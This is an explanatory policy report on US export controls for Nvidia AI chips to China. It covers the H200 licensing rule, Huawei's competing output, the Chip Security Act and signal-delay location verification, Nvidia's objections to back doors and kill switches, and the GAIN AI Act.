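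The laboratory test measured the chip's performance before it left the United States, which would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip than the licence allowed, but it could not show where the chip went afterwards. BIS asked for a description of the buyer's physical security and a list of remote users from countries of concern, but did not require location verification.

The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for H200s in Singapore.

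The government could collect its 25% because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from any country other than the United States. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import duty on chips of roughly this class, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Because the duty applied when the chips entered the country, it was not, at least in form, a tax on exports.

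In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Kessler, said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which was close to Nvidia's own reasoning.

### Processing speed and memory in the H20, H200 and Blackwell

Nvidia still could not sell China chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. By Nvidia's published specifications, the B200, a standard Blackwell chip, exceeds both January limits. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Congress was close to writing the Blackwell ban into law through the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep it in place for at least 18 months.

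| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,830 | about 36,000 | below 21,000 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | about 180 GB | none |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | about 8 TB/s | below 6.5 TB/s |

The gap between the H20 and the H200 is very large in processing speed and small in memory bandwidth. How much that matters depends on the work. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all of those weights from memory, so the top speed is the bandwidth divided by 70 gigabytes:

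- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second
- H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69 tokens a second
- B200: 8,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 114 tokens a second

At this task the H20 beats the H100, despite its far lower TPP. The advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, and processing speed becomes the limit again. Training also depends mainly on processing speed. With the H200 decision, the administration went from allowing a chip that was good for some kinds of inference to allowing one that developers had used to train frontier models.

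By November 2026, however, Nvidia had started shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, so the H200 was two generations behind.

### The argument from dependence

Nvidia's case for selling has four premises:

1. Chinese developers will build AI on some company's chips, whether or not the United States lets them buy American ones.
2. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, they will stay with American hardware and software.
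3. If they cannot, their money will go to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, which will use it to improve its products and compete with American companies.
4. Nvidia will lose revenue that would have paid for research, which will weaken the American lead.

Huang said in an April 2026 podcast interview that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

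The premise about software depends on CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia has developed for its chips since 2006. Developers have written a great deal of AI software for CUDA, and engineers must rewrite and retune some of it to run well on Huawei chips. A company that has done that work has less reason to return to Nvidia. If many Chinese companies did it, they would also improve Huawei's software for other users, including those abroad.

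Supporters of the controls reply that China is short of computing power, so every chip sold lets its companies train and run more AI models. They regard Chinese dependence on American technology as a distant and uncertain benefit, whereas an H200 is useful to a Chinese developer immediately.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an Nvidia chip sold to China would replace a Huawei chip or add to China's total. Suppose Chinese companies want 300 units of computing power a year and Huawei can make only 100. Huawei will sell all 100 whether or not Nvidia is in the market, so 100 units from Nvidia raise China's total from 100 to 200. If Huawei could make 300, the same sale would take 100 units of sales from Huawei and leave China's total at 300. The argument for controls is strongest in the first case, and Nvidia's argument is strongest in the second.

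### Huawei's output and China's share of computing power

The evidence from 2026 suggests a shortage. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chip output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. It also estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's most powerful chip, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

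Other estimates rate Huawei's individual chips more highly. A February 2026 study by MUFG Americas put the older Ascend 910C close to the H100 in computing speed and far ahead of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. But even good chips add little to China's total computing power if Huawei can't make many of them.

Huawei's main obstacle to making more AI chips is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects that Chinese factories will not produce enough of it for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. This weakens the claim that Nvidia's lost sales fund Huawei's rise, because extra revenue cannot increase the supply of memory, at least in the short run. Over time, the money could pay for new memory factories, and a guaranteed home market would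 make investors more willing to finance them.

Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, up at least 60%, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers had overtaken Nvidia in China by June. These figures support Nvidia's prediction that Chinese chipmakers would gain in its absence. But Nvidia is still far larger, with $107.6 billion in data centre revenue in a single quarter, about nine times what Huawei expected from AI chips in a year.

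At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had been falling. Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

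Export controls probably contributed to the decline in China's share, but American spending would have reduced it anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. China's share of ownership also understates what Chinese developers can use, because they have rented chips in other countries. BIS did not restrict such rentals until November 2026.

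Researchers usually make these comparisons in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method. An H200 counts as one H100 and an H20 as 0.15. Like TPP, the method ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20 for inference. The totals therefore understate how useful some of the H20s that China bought before April 2025 were.

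### What happened to H200 sales

The January rule gave Nvidia much of what it had asked for, but sales were slow to follow. According to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026), Kessler disclosed only in mid-July that deliveries had begun, in very small numbers, and they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. In its February and August 2026 forecasts, Nvidia told investors it was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

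Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. But Beijing limited H200 imports to reduce China's reliance on American technology. In early November about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, and several of the largest had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months.

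Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s, far fewer than a stockpile of 600,000. The sales figure is much closer to the reported deliveries to the internet companies, since ten buyers with 10,000 chips each would have paid about $3 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the two sources may have overstated the stockpile.

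Even 10,000 H200s, the smaller figure, would give one company the means to train a large model. At theoretical peak speed, the chips could reach the 2023 reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days, though a real training run would take longer.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who was briefly standing in for Huang as chief executive, said without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. The January licensing policy remained in place.

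### What Beijing's restrictions mean for the argument

The Chinese government turned away chips that its own companies wanted to buy. This supports Nvidia on one point, because Chinese officials evidently thought that relying on American chips was a weakness. But Beijing's ability to refuse sales that the United States permits is a problem for the plan to create that reliance.

Washington is partly responsible for China's limits on chip imports. China's dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. That cutoff gave China good reason to look for other suppliers, even after Washington reversed it. Nvidia can fairly argue that a steadier policy would have given Chinese officials less cause for alarm. But China was trying to build its own chip industry before the first controls in 2022, so it might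 have limited imports anyway.

Chinese developers did not quickly abandon Nvidia, either. Many still wanted its hardware for training in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though Chinese chips had begun to compete seriously for inference. This is consistent with the view that Nvidia's CUDA software creates a strong attachment to its chips. But that attachment survived a long period with almost no legal sales, so the United States had less to lose by withholding chips than Nvidia suggested. A few more years without Nvidia could still erode the attachment.

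Huawei's growth in 2026 is weaker evidence against American controls than it appears, because for most of that year the United States was willing to license the H200 and Beijing was blocking its import. The American restrictions of 2025 may have helped Huawei win its first large customers, but Chinese import policy protected Huawei's market afterwards.

### Nvidia's revenue and American research

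The evidence least supports the claim that lost Chinese sales weaken American research. In the quarter of the H20 write-down, Nvidia spent $4.0 billion on research and development, 47% more than a year earlier. Its quarterly revenue then grew from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion by October 2026, with very little from China. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales made up 2% of the October 2026 total.

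In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion. An extra few billion dollars from China would have increased its profit, but the company could already afford to spend far more on research than it did.

The premise could become more persuasive if demand elsewhere fell, since China would then be a larger share of the market. It might also apply more strongly to a smaller chipmaker such as AMD. In 2025 and 2026, though, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew by many times the revenue it lost in China.

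## May to December 2025: the chip-tracking bill, how location verification works, and the back-door objection

On 8 May 2025, five days before BIS announced the repeal of the diffusion rule, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have made location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explained in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS had no reliable way of learning where a chip went after its first export. Estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 ranged from tens of thousands to a million. The leading proposal for checking locations was to time how long a chip took to respond to a message, which BIS had suggested to data-centre operators under the diffusion rule. Nvidia warned that controls built into chips could become back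 doors, hidden ways into a system that bypass its security.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Bill Foster, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, had already described a similar plan in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster and three House colleagues from both parties introduced a companion to Cotton's bill on 15 May. Like the Senate version, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) set the following deadlines:

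- *180 days after the bill became law:* The secretary would require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country.
- *Also 180 days:* Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering.
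- *One year:* The secretary, working with the secretary of defense, would study further security measures and report to Congress.
- *Two years after the study:* The secretary would have to require any further measures that the study had found appropriate.

Cotton's bill allowed software, firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions), hardware or a physical security measure to meet the first requirement, as long as the technique was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

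The bill covered chips in both tiers of the 2023 controls and computers containing them, and it applied to exports to every foreign country. An H100 bound for London would have needed location verification just like one bound for Malaysia. The bill had no exception for gaming hardware, so it appears to have covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card.

The bill allowed but did not require the secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Starting two years after the bill became law, the secretary would also advise Congress each year on whether to loosen export rules for chips with approved security measures. Supporters hoped this would let American companies sell more chips to countries with a high risk of smuggling.

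By 15 July the House had begun to soften the text. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which left more room for checks outside the chip. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a March 2026 version accepted periodic inspections as one of several options.

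### How signal delay limits distance

In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne explained how regulators could apply signal timing to AI chips in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The method uses "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers in known places. One check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
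2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the challenge is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server times the response, so the method does not depend on the chip's own clock.

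Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms). The signal has to travel there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 4 ms, it must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, would take at least 25 ms because the city is over 2,500 kilometres from Singapore. Even a reply from the island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 ms. The 4 ms reply therefore rules out both places, whatever the chip's owner claims.

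The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore. It could be in Malaysia, since Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres away, or in Indonesia, parts of which are closer. A second server can rule out Singapore. If the chip also answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 1 ms, it must be within 100 kilometres of that city. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine measurements from several servers into one estimate of the chip's location.

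Brass and Aarne tested the idea with real network measurements between data centres, though not with AI chips. In their example, a Japanese company buys a chip for use in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Signals between the two cities took an average of 4.665 ms one way, which would put the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and make a location in China implausible. If the company secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 ms and the radius would grow to 4,848 kilometres, which covers much of China as well as all of Japan.

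A signal can travel faster through air or space, where light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, than through fibre. A regulator could use this higher speed to set a limit that nobody could beat. But the limit for the chip in Tokyo would grow to about 1,400 kilometres, which takes in parts of north-eastern China, so an honest owner would fail the check. Brass and Aarne found that the stricter calculation might wrongly fail lawful chips in more than half of cases.

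### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The calculation gives only a maximum distance. A 30 ms reply to the Singapore server would mean the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of it, so the chip could be in the same building or as far away as Shenzhen.

A reply can be slow for many innocent reasons. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and it can wait in queues. IAPS cites a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A chip that replies in 356 ms could be up to 35,600 kilometres away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that slow doesn't rule out any location.

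Network congestion can only delay a reply, so the fastest of many replies is the most informative. An undated technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends about 20 measurements in a row and further checks over hours or days. If every reply is slow, the owner has failed to show that the chip is outside China, but officials have no proof of smuggling and can ask for other evidence.

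This also means that a smuggler who delays replies on purpose can hide a chip's location but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. Delays are more useful against a system that tries to pinpoint a chip by treating longer times as longer distances. In earlier research cited by IAPS, added delays moved the estimated position of an internet computer by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Checking only whether a chip could be in a forbidden country is therefore more secure than trying to find its exact location.

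A smuggler could also lease a private cable with less traffic and a more direct route. This would help against a system that allows for ordinary internet delays when it calculates distance, but not against one that uses the simple fibre limit, since a signal from Shenzhen would still need 25 ms to reach Singapore and return.

The method works worst near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdańsk could rule out that a chip was in Kaliningrad only if the chip replied in less than about 1 ms. Ordinary equipment delays could make the reply slower than that. Brass and Aarne suggest placing servers more densely near restricted countries, but estimate that several dozen worldwide would be enough to check that chips are outside those countries.

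### The secret key

The response time reflects the distance to whichever machine holds the key. If a smuggler copied a chip's key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could answer in 4 ms while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Scott Best, a chip-security engineer at Rambus, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that authenticated connections could solve the problem of trusting the replies.

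Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have secret keys for attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software to a remote computer. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that the key was on the chip itself and hard to remove without highly specialised tools. However, a smuggler has physical access to the chip for as long as an attack takes, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says that Nvidia did not design this security system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with such access.

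Each chip has its own key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. That would be a much greater obstacle to a company trying to hide a cluster of 10,000 chips than to a government laboratory that wanted to study one. The GPU also relies on an ordinary processor in the same server to pass its messages to the internet. Engineers have to make sure that this processor can only relay the GPU's signed replies, not produce them.

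### Tests on real chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have built a basic version of delay-based verification for Nvidia's H100. The prototype shows that the method can run on existing hardware, but the paper gives no figures for its accuracy, such as how often it would clear a smuggled chip or flag a lawful one.

In a more detailed experiment, Tee and Happel tried to identify GPUs by the tiny manufacturing differences that make each one behave slightly differently, instead of by a secret key. In their program, many parts of the chip try to update a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. The server can change a starting number to get a different fingerprint each time, which prevents an owner from replaying an old answer.

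Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the registered record, and the other two tested whether the program could recognise the chip. The program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match from a pair of runs.

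This is a promising result from a small sample. The perfect score is statistically consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 mistakes among a million chips. The chips would also become harder to tell apart as their number grew. Tee and Happel did not show that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves to another building.

Timing is another obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the few milliseconds that a location check has to measure. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the distance estimate would be off by 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel note that an owner who made the program run faster could use the time saved to hide that the chip had been moved. They measured how well they could identify chips but did not test whether they could locate them.

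The accuracy figures that supporters cite come from studies of ordinary internet computers. Researchers in Europe located computers with a typical error of less than 100 kilometres using 80 servers, according to the undated outline, and researchers in the United States had similar precision using 450. An AI chip in a data centre should respond similarly, but firewalls and the extra signing step could slow its response. A regulator would need to run trials in several countries before penalising anyone for a failed check.

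### Cost and timing

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware alone would cost up to $1 million, and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest annual figure is about 0.03% of Nvidia's $44.1 billion revenue in the quarter before the bill was introduced.

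There is more disagreement about how long it would take. Petrie, who once worked on firmware at Intel, thought Nvidia could make the necessary update without much work. Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be in use within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and describes the method as relatively imprecise.

These estimates may describe different products. A software update that catches careless smugglers is much easier to build than a system that can withstand a well-funded government, because that system would need stronger protection for the key. The bill's original 180 days might have been enough for the software update. By December 2025, seven months after the bill's introduction, Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software.

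### Satellite positioning, owners' declarations and inspections

Phones and cars find their location with satellite signals, which can be accurate to about three metres. Data centres receive these signals poorly because walls and metal equipment block them. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and researchers have imitated them with equipment costing about $200, so a chip that relied on them could report a false location. Europe's Galileo satellites send authenticated signals that are harder to fake. The undated outline suggests using them as a supplement near borders, though the owner would have to install an antenna.

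The cheapest way to verify location is to check documents. An exporter can collect a signed declaration from the owner of where the chips will be and compare it with invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as low because people can forge documents or hide behind shell companies. Chips are also hard to trace after resale, since Nvidia's often pass through server makers, distributors and many small resellers. An American seller is generally not responsible for what a later owner does unless it knew that a diversion was planned.

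An inspector who visits the data centre can count the chips, check their serial numbers and make sure they work. This is one of the most reliable methods, but it takes time and staff, and BIS is short of both. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bureau's limited resources made it almost impossible to suppress smuggling. Inspectors also need a record of which chips should be there, and they can be fooled. In a 2026 case, prosecutors alleged that defendants linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors fake servers with copied serial numbers.

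Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage. An inspector can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to fake the inspection with a pre-recorded or AI-generated video.

A less familiar option is to choose chips at random and tell the owner to send them to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to bring a chip back from China. If a company has secretly sold 10% of its chips and officials ask for 20 at random, the chance that it still has all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so officials would detect the sale about 88% of the time. The disruption would be modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 advanced GPUs each year.

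| Method | Cost | Reliability against a dishonest owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Low | High for ruling out distant countries, if the key is safe | Works only when the chip is online |
| Satellite positioning | Moderate; needs an antenna | Low with ordinary civilian signals | Poor reception indoors and easy to imitate |
| Owner's declaration and documents | Low | Low | Forgery and resale |
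| On-site inspection | High | High | Needs many staff and a good record of chips |
| Random return of chips | Moderate | High | Needs a registry and trained embassy staff |

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining these methods. Regular checks of signal delay could cover all connected chips, and inspectors could visit only the places where something looked wrong.

Signal delay cannot detect a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and a smuggler can keep a stolen chip away from the landmark servers. To notice that a chip had stopped answering, or had never started, officials would need a list of all the chips that should answer, and the bill left that list optional. They would also have to distinguish smuggled chips from those in "air-gapped" data centres, which have no outside connection for security reasons. A location check can therefore separate an honest owner's chips from doubtful ones,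 which somebody still has to investigate.

### Beijing's summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20. Nvidia had announced 17 days earlier that the US government would license the chip for sale in China again.

The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips was "mature" (TRT World, 2025). It cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for supporting documents (China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the chips had no back doors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control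 them" (Fortune, 2025).

The regulator was right about the lawmakers, but their bill had not passed. Its second claim went further than the published research. Brass and Aarne had argued that existing security features could probably support location checks after an update, but they had not found a tracker already at work. They had also discussed remote shutdown as a possible future use. When Nvidia did build location software, it planned to release it first on Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H20.

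A location check would also have revealed little about a lawfully sold H20, since it would show the chip in China, where the licence allowed it to be. Remote shutdown would have threatened a Chinese buyer much more, because an American official could have disabled a legally purchased chip. Chinese officials had their own reason to oppose location checks, since the American bill was meant to catch chips smuggled into China.

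### Nvidia's case against back doors and kill switches

Days after the summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and never should.

Nvidia's main argument was that anyone who discovered a secret way to control a chip could use it, including criminals and hostile governments. Its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so one flaw could be dangerous in many places. Engineers normally protect such systems with several layers of security, whereas a built-in control would create a single point of failure. Nvidia pointed out that when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, governments and companies hurried to remove them.

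Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip as a historical example, as Oracle's Ken Glueck had done in arguing against the diffusion rule. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption chip in 1993 with a way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government's access made people distrust the product. Nvidia argued that a kill switch would likewise damage confidence in American technology.

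Nvidia also addressed the comparison to phones, which their owners can locate or erase after a theft. It accepted optional software that the user controls, but objected to a permanent hardware control that someone else operates, which it likened to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

These are good arguments against kill switches, and most supporters of the bill did not dispute them. But Nvidia directed them at proposals to disable chips remotely. In its post, it did not discuss signal delay or the Chip Security Act, whose first requirement was to verify where chips were. In earlier comments quoted by AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged that sending "limited telemetry", including location, was technically feasible.

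### Reporting a location and shutting down a chip

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answered Nvidia in its publication *The Chip Security Act*. It argued that a delay-based check could not change what a chip did. The chip would sign a number and send it back, and would keep running at full speed even if someone had moved it to China. The check would not give anyone access to the models or data on the chip, unlike the Clipper Chip, which the government had designed to make messages readable.

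The technical distinction is sound, because a program that only answers challenges needs no command to turn the chip off. It also reveals little about the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip could delay its replies to reveal to a server only that it is in an allowed region.

The legal reply was weaker when the bill was new. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that could hinder how a chip works. That clause comes from a later version, and the May 2025 text had nothing like it. Cotton's bill required the commerce secretary to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the secretary found such a method appropriate, it would have become mandatory without another vote in Congress. Nvidia therefore had good reason to fear that location checks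 could lead to kill switches. Some supporters of location checks had also suggested slowing or disabling chips that failed them.

Part of the objection holds even for a system that only reports locations. Nvidia's distinction between optional software and compulsory controls is hard to preserve in a measure against smuggling, because a smuggler would turn off anything optional. An effective check has to carry consequences for owners who refuse it. Those consequences could be legal, such as an inspection or the loss of future supplies, so the chip would not need a kill switch. But owners would still lose the free choice that Nvidia described.

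A badly written update to the location software could also weaken the protection of customers' confidential data. The software would need access to the chip's key, and the same security system protects that data. Cotton's bill required officials to consider new vulnerabilities when they studied later measures, but not for the first location requirement, which had the shortest deadline. A longer deadline and outside security tests would have dealt with much of this concern.

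Privacy is a smaller problem, though supporters played it down too much. The CAIS Action Fund wrote that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the May 2025 bill also let the commerce secretary verify locations directly and keep a record of every exported chip and its user. The record would be useful to spies as well as export officials, especially if it showed where an allied government kept its chips. The bill required the secretary to prioritise confidentiality, but only for the later measures.

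The concern about trust is the hardest to answer with better engineering, because foreign customers may avoid chips they believe the United States can control, even if they are wrong. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 when the tracking requirement was still a proposal. Foreign customers might accept open-source software that their own experts could inspect. A clear legal ban on kill switches would also help, though a later Congress could repeal it.

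### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software measures

On 10 December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from how long communication with Nvidia's servers took. Brass and Aarne had proposed the same principle. The software's accuracy would be similar to that of other internet-based location services.

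Nvidia's public announcement presented the product mainly as a tool for managing data centres. It listed power use, temperature, memory bandwidth, errors and the condition of links between chips, but did not mention signal delay. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could determine a chip's physical location. The official's description to Reuters is therefore the most specific evidence for the location feature.

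Nvidia later released the software for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects measurements from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. Customers can group their machines into "compute zones" by location, but the software appears to record where the customer enrolled the machines without independently checking their location.

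The software also checks that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The chip produces measurements and signs them with its built-in certificate. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. The service works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Nvidia offers the signed check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This excludes the H100, H200 and H20, the Hopper models at the centre of the disputes over China up to the end of 2025.

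Nvidia designed the agent to be read-only, so it can report on a chip but cannot change its settings or shut it down. Nvidia also made the agent's code public so that outsiders could look for hidden functions. These choices address much of the back-door objection. They also show that Nvidia could collect detailed information from customers' chips without a kill switch, including far more about a data centre's activity than a delay-based location check would need.

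As announced in December 2025, though, the software was voluntary, and Nvidia did not change its position on mandatory checks until 2026. An honest cloud company could use the software to show regulators that its chips were where they should be, but a smuggler could choose not to install it, and without a registry or a duty to report, nobody would know those chips were missing.

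## September to December 2025: the GAIN AI Act and its removal from the defence bill

On 2 September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Unlike the Chip Security Act, it did not require anyone to track chips after export.

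Banks and Warren submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which members of Congress often attach other proposals. The House and Senate each pass a version of the bill, and negotiators then agree on a final text. The Senate's version included the act, but the negotiators left it out in December after opposition from Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the White House.

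### Which chips and buyers the proposal covered

The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), counted a chip as advanced if it met any of several tests. Two used total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, with the same minimums as the lower tier of the 2023 controls. Others used memory bandwidth and link speed. The H20 fell below the limits on processing speed, but the amendment covered it because its memory bandwidth was far above the threshold of 1,400 gigabytes a second.

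The amendment required a licence to export these chips anywhere except three groups of partner countries. If the customer was in a country under an American arms embargo or in a "country of concern", the seller also had to certify that American buyers had priority. A country of concern was any country that the director of national intelligence believed hosted, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country.

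The amendment began with a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, that the government should refuse licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) described this threshold as a ban on selling the H100 outside the United States, but the amendment's binding clauses contained no such ban.

According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the version the Senate passed on 9 October also required sellers to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home market. A chipmaker could hardly certify that for a customer such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad.

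The sponsors then introduced two separate, narrower bills, which both dropped the sense of Congress and the condition about competition abroad. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 31 October. Banks and Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 6 November with four other senators, including Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

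| | September amendment | House bill, October | Senate bill, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for | Most countries outside three partner groups | Buyers from countries of concern | Buyers from countries of concern |
| Countries of concern | Depended on an intelligence assessment | Fixed list | Fixed list |
| Chips not designed or marketed for data centres | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
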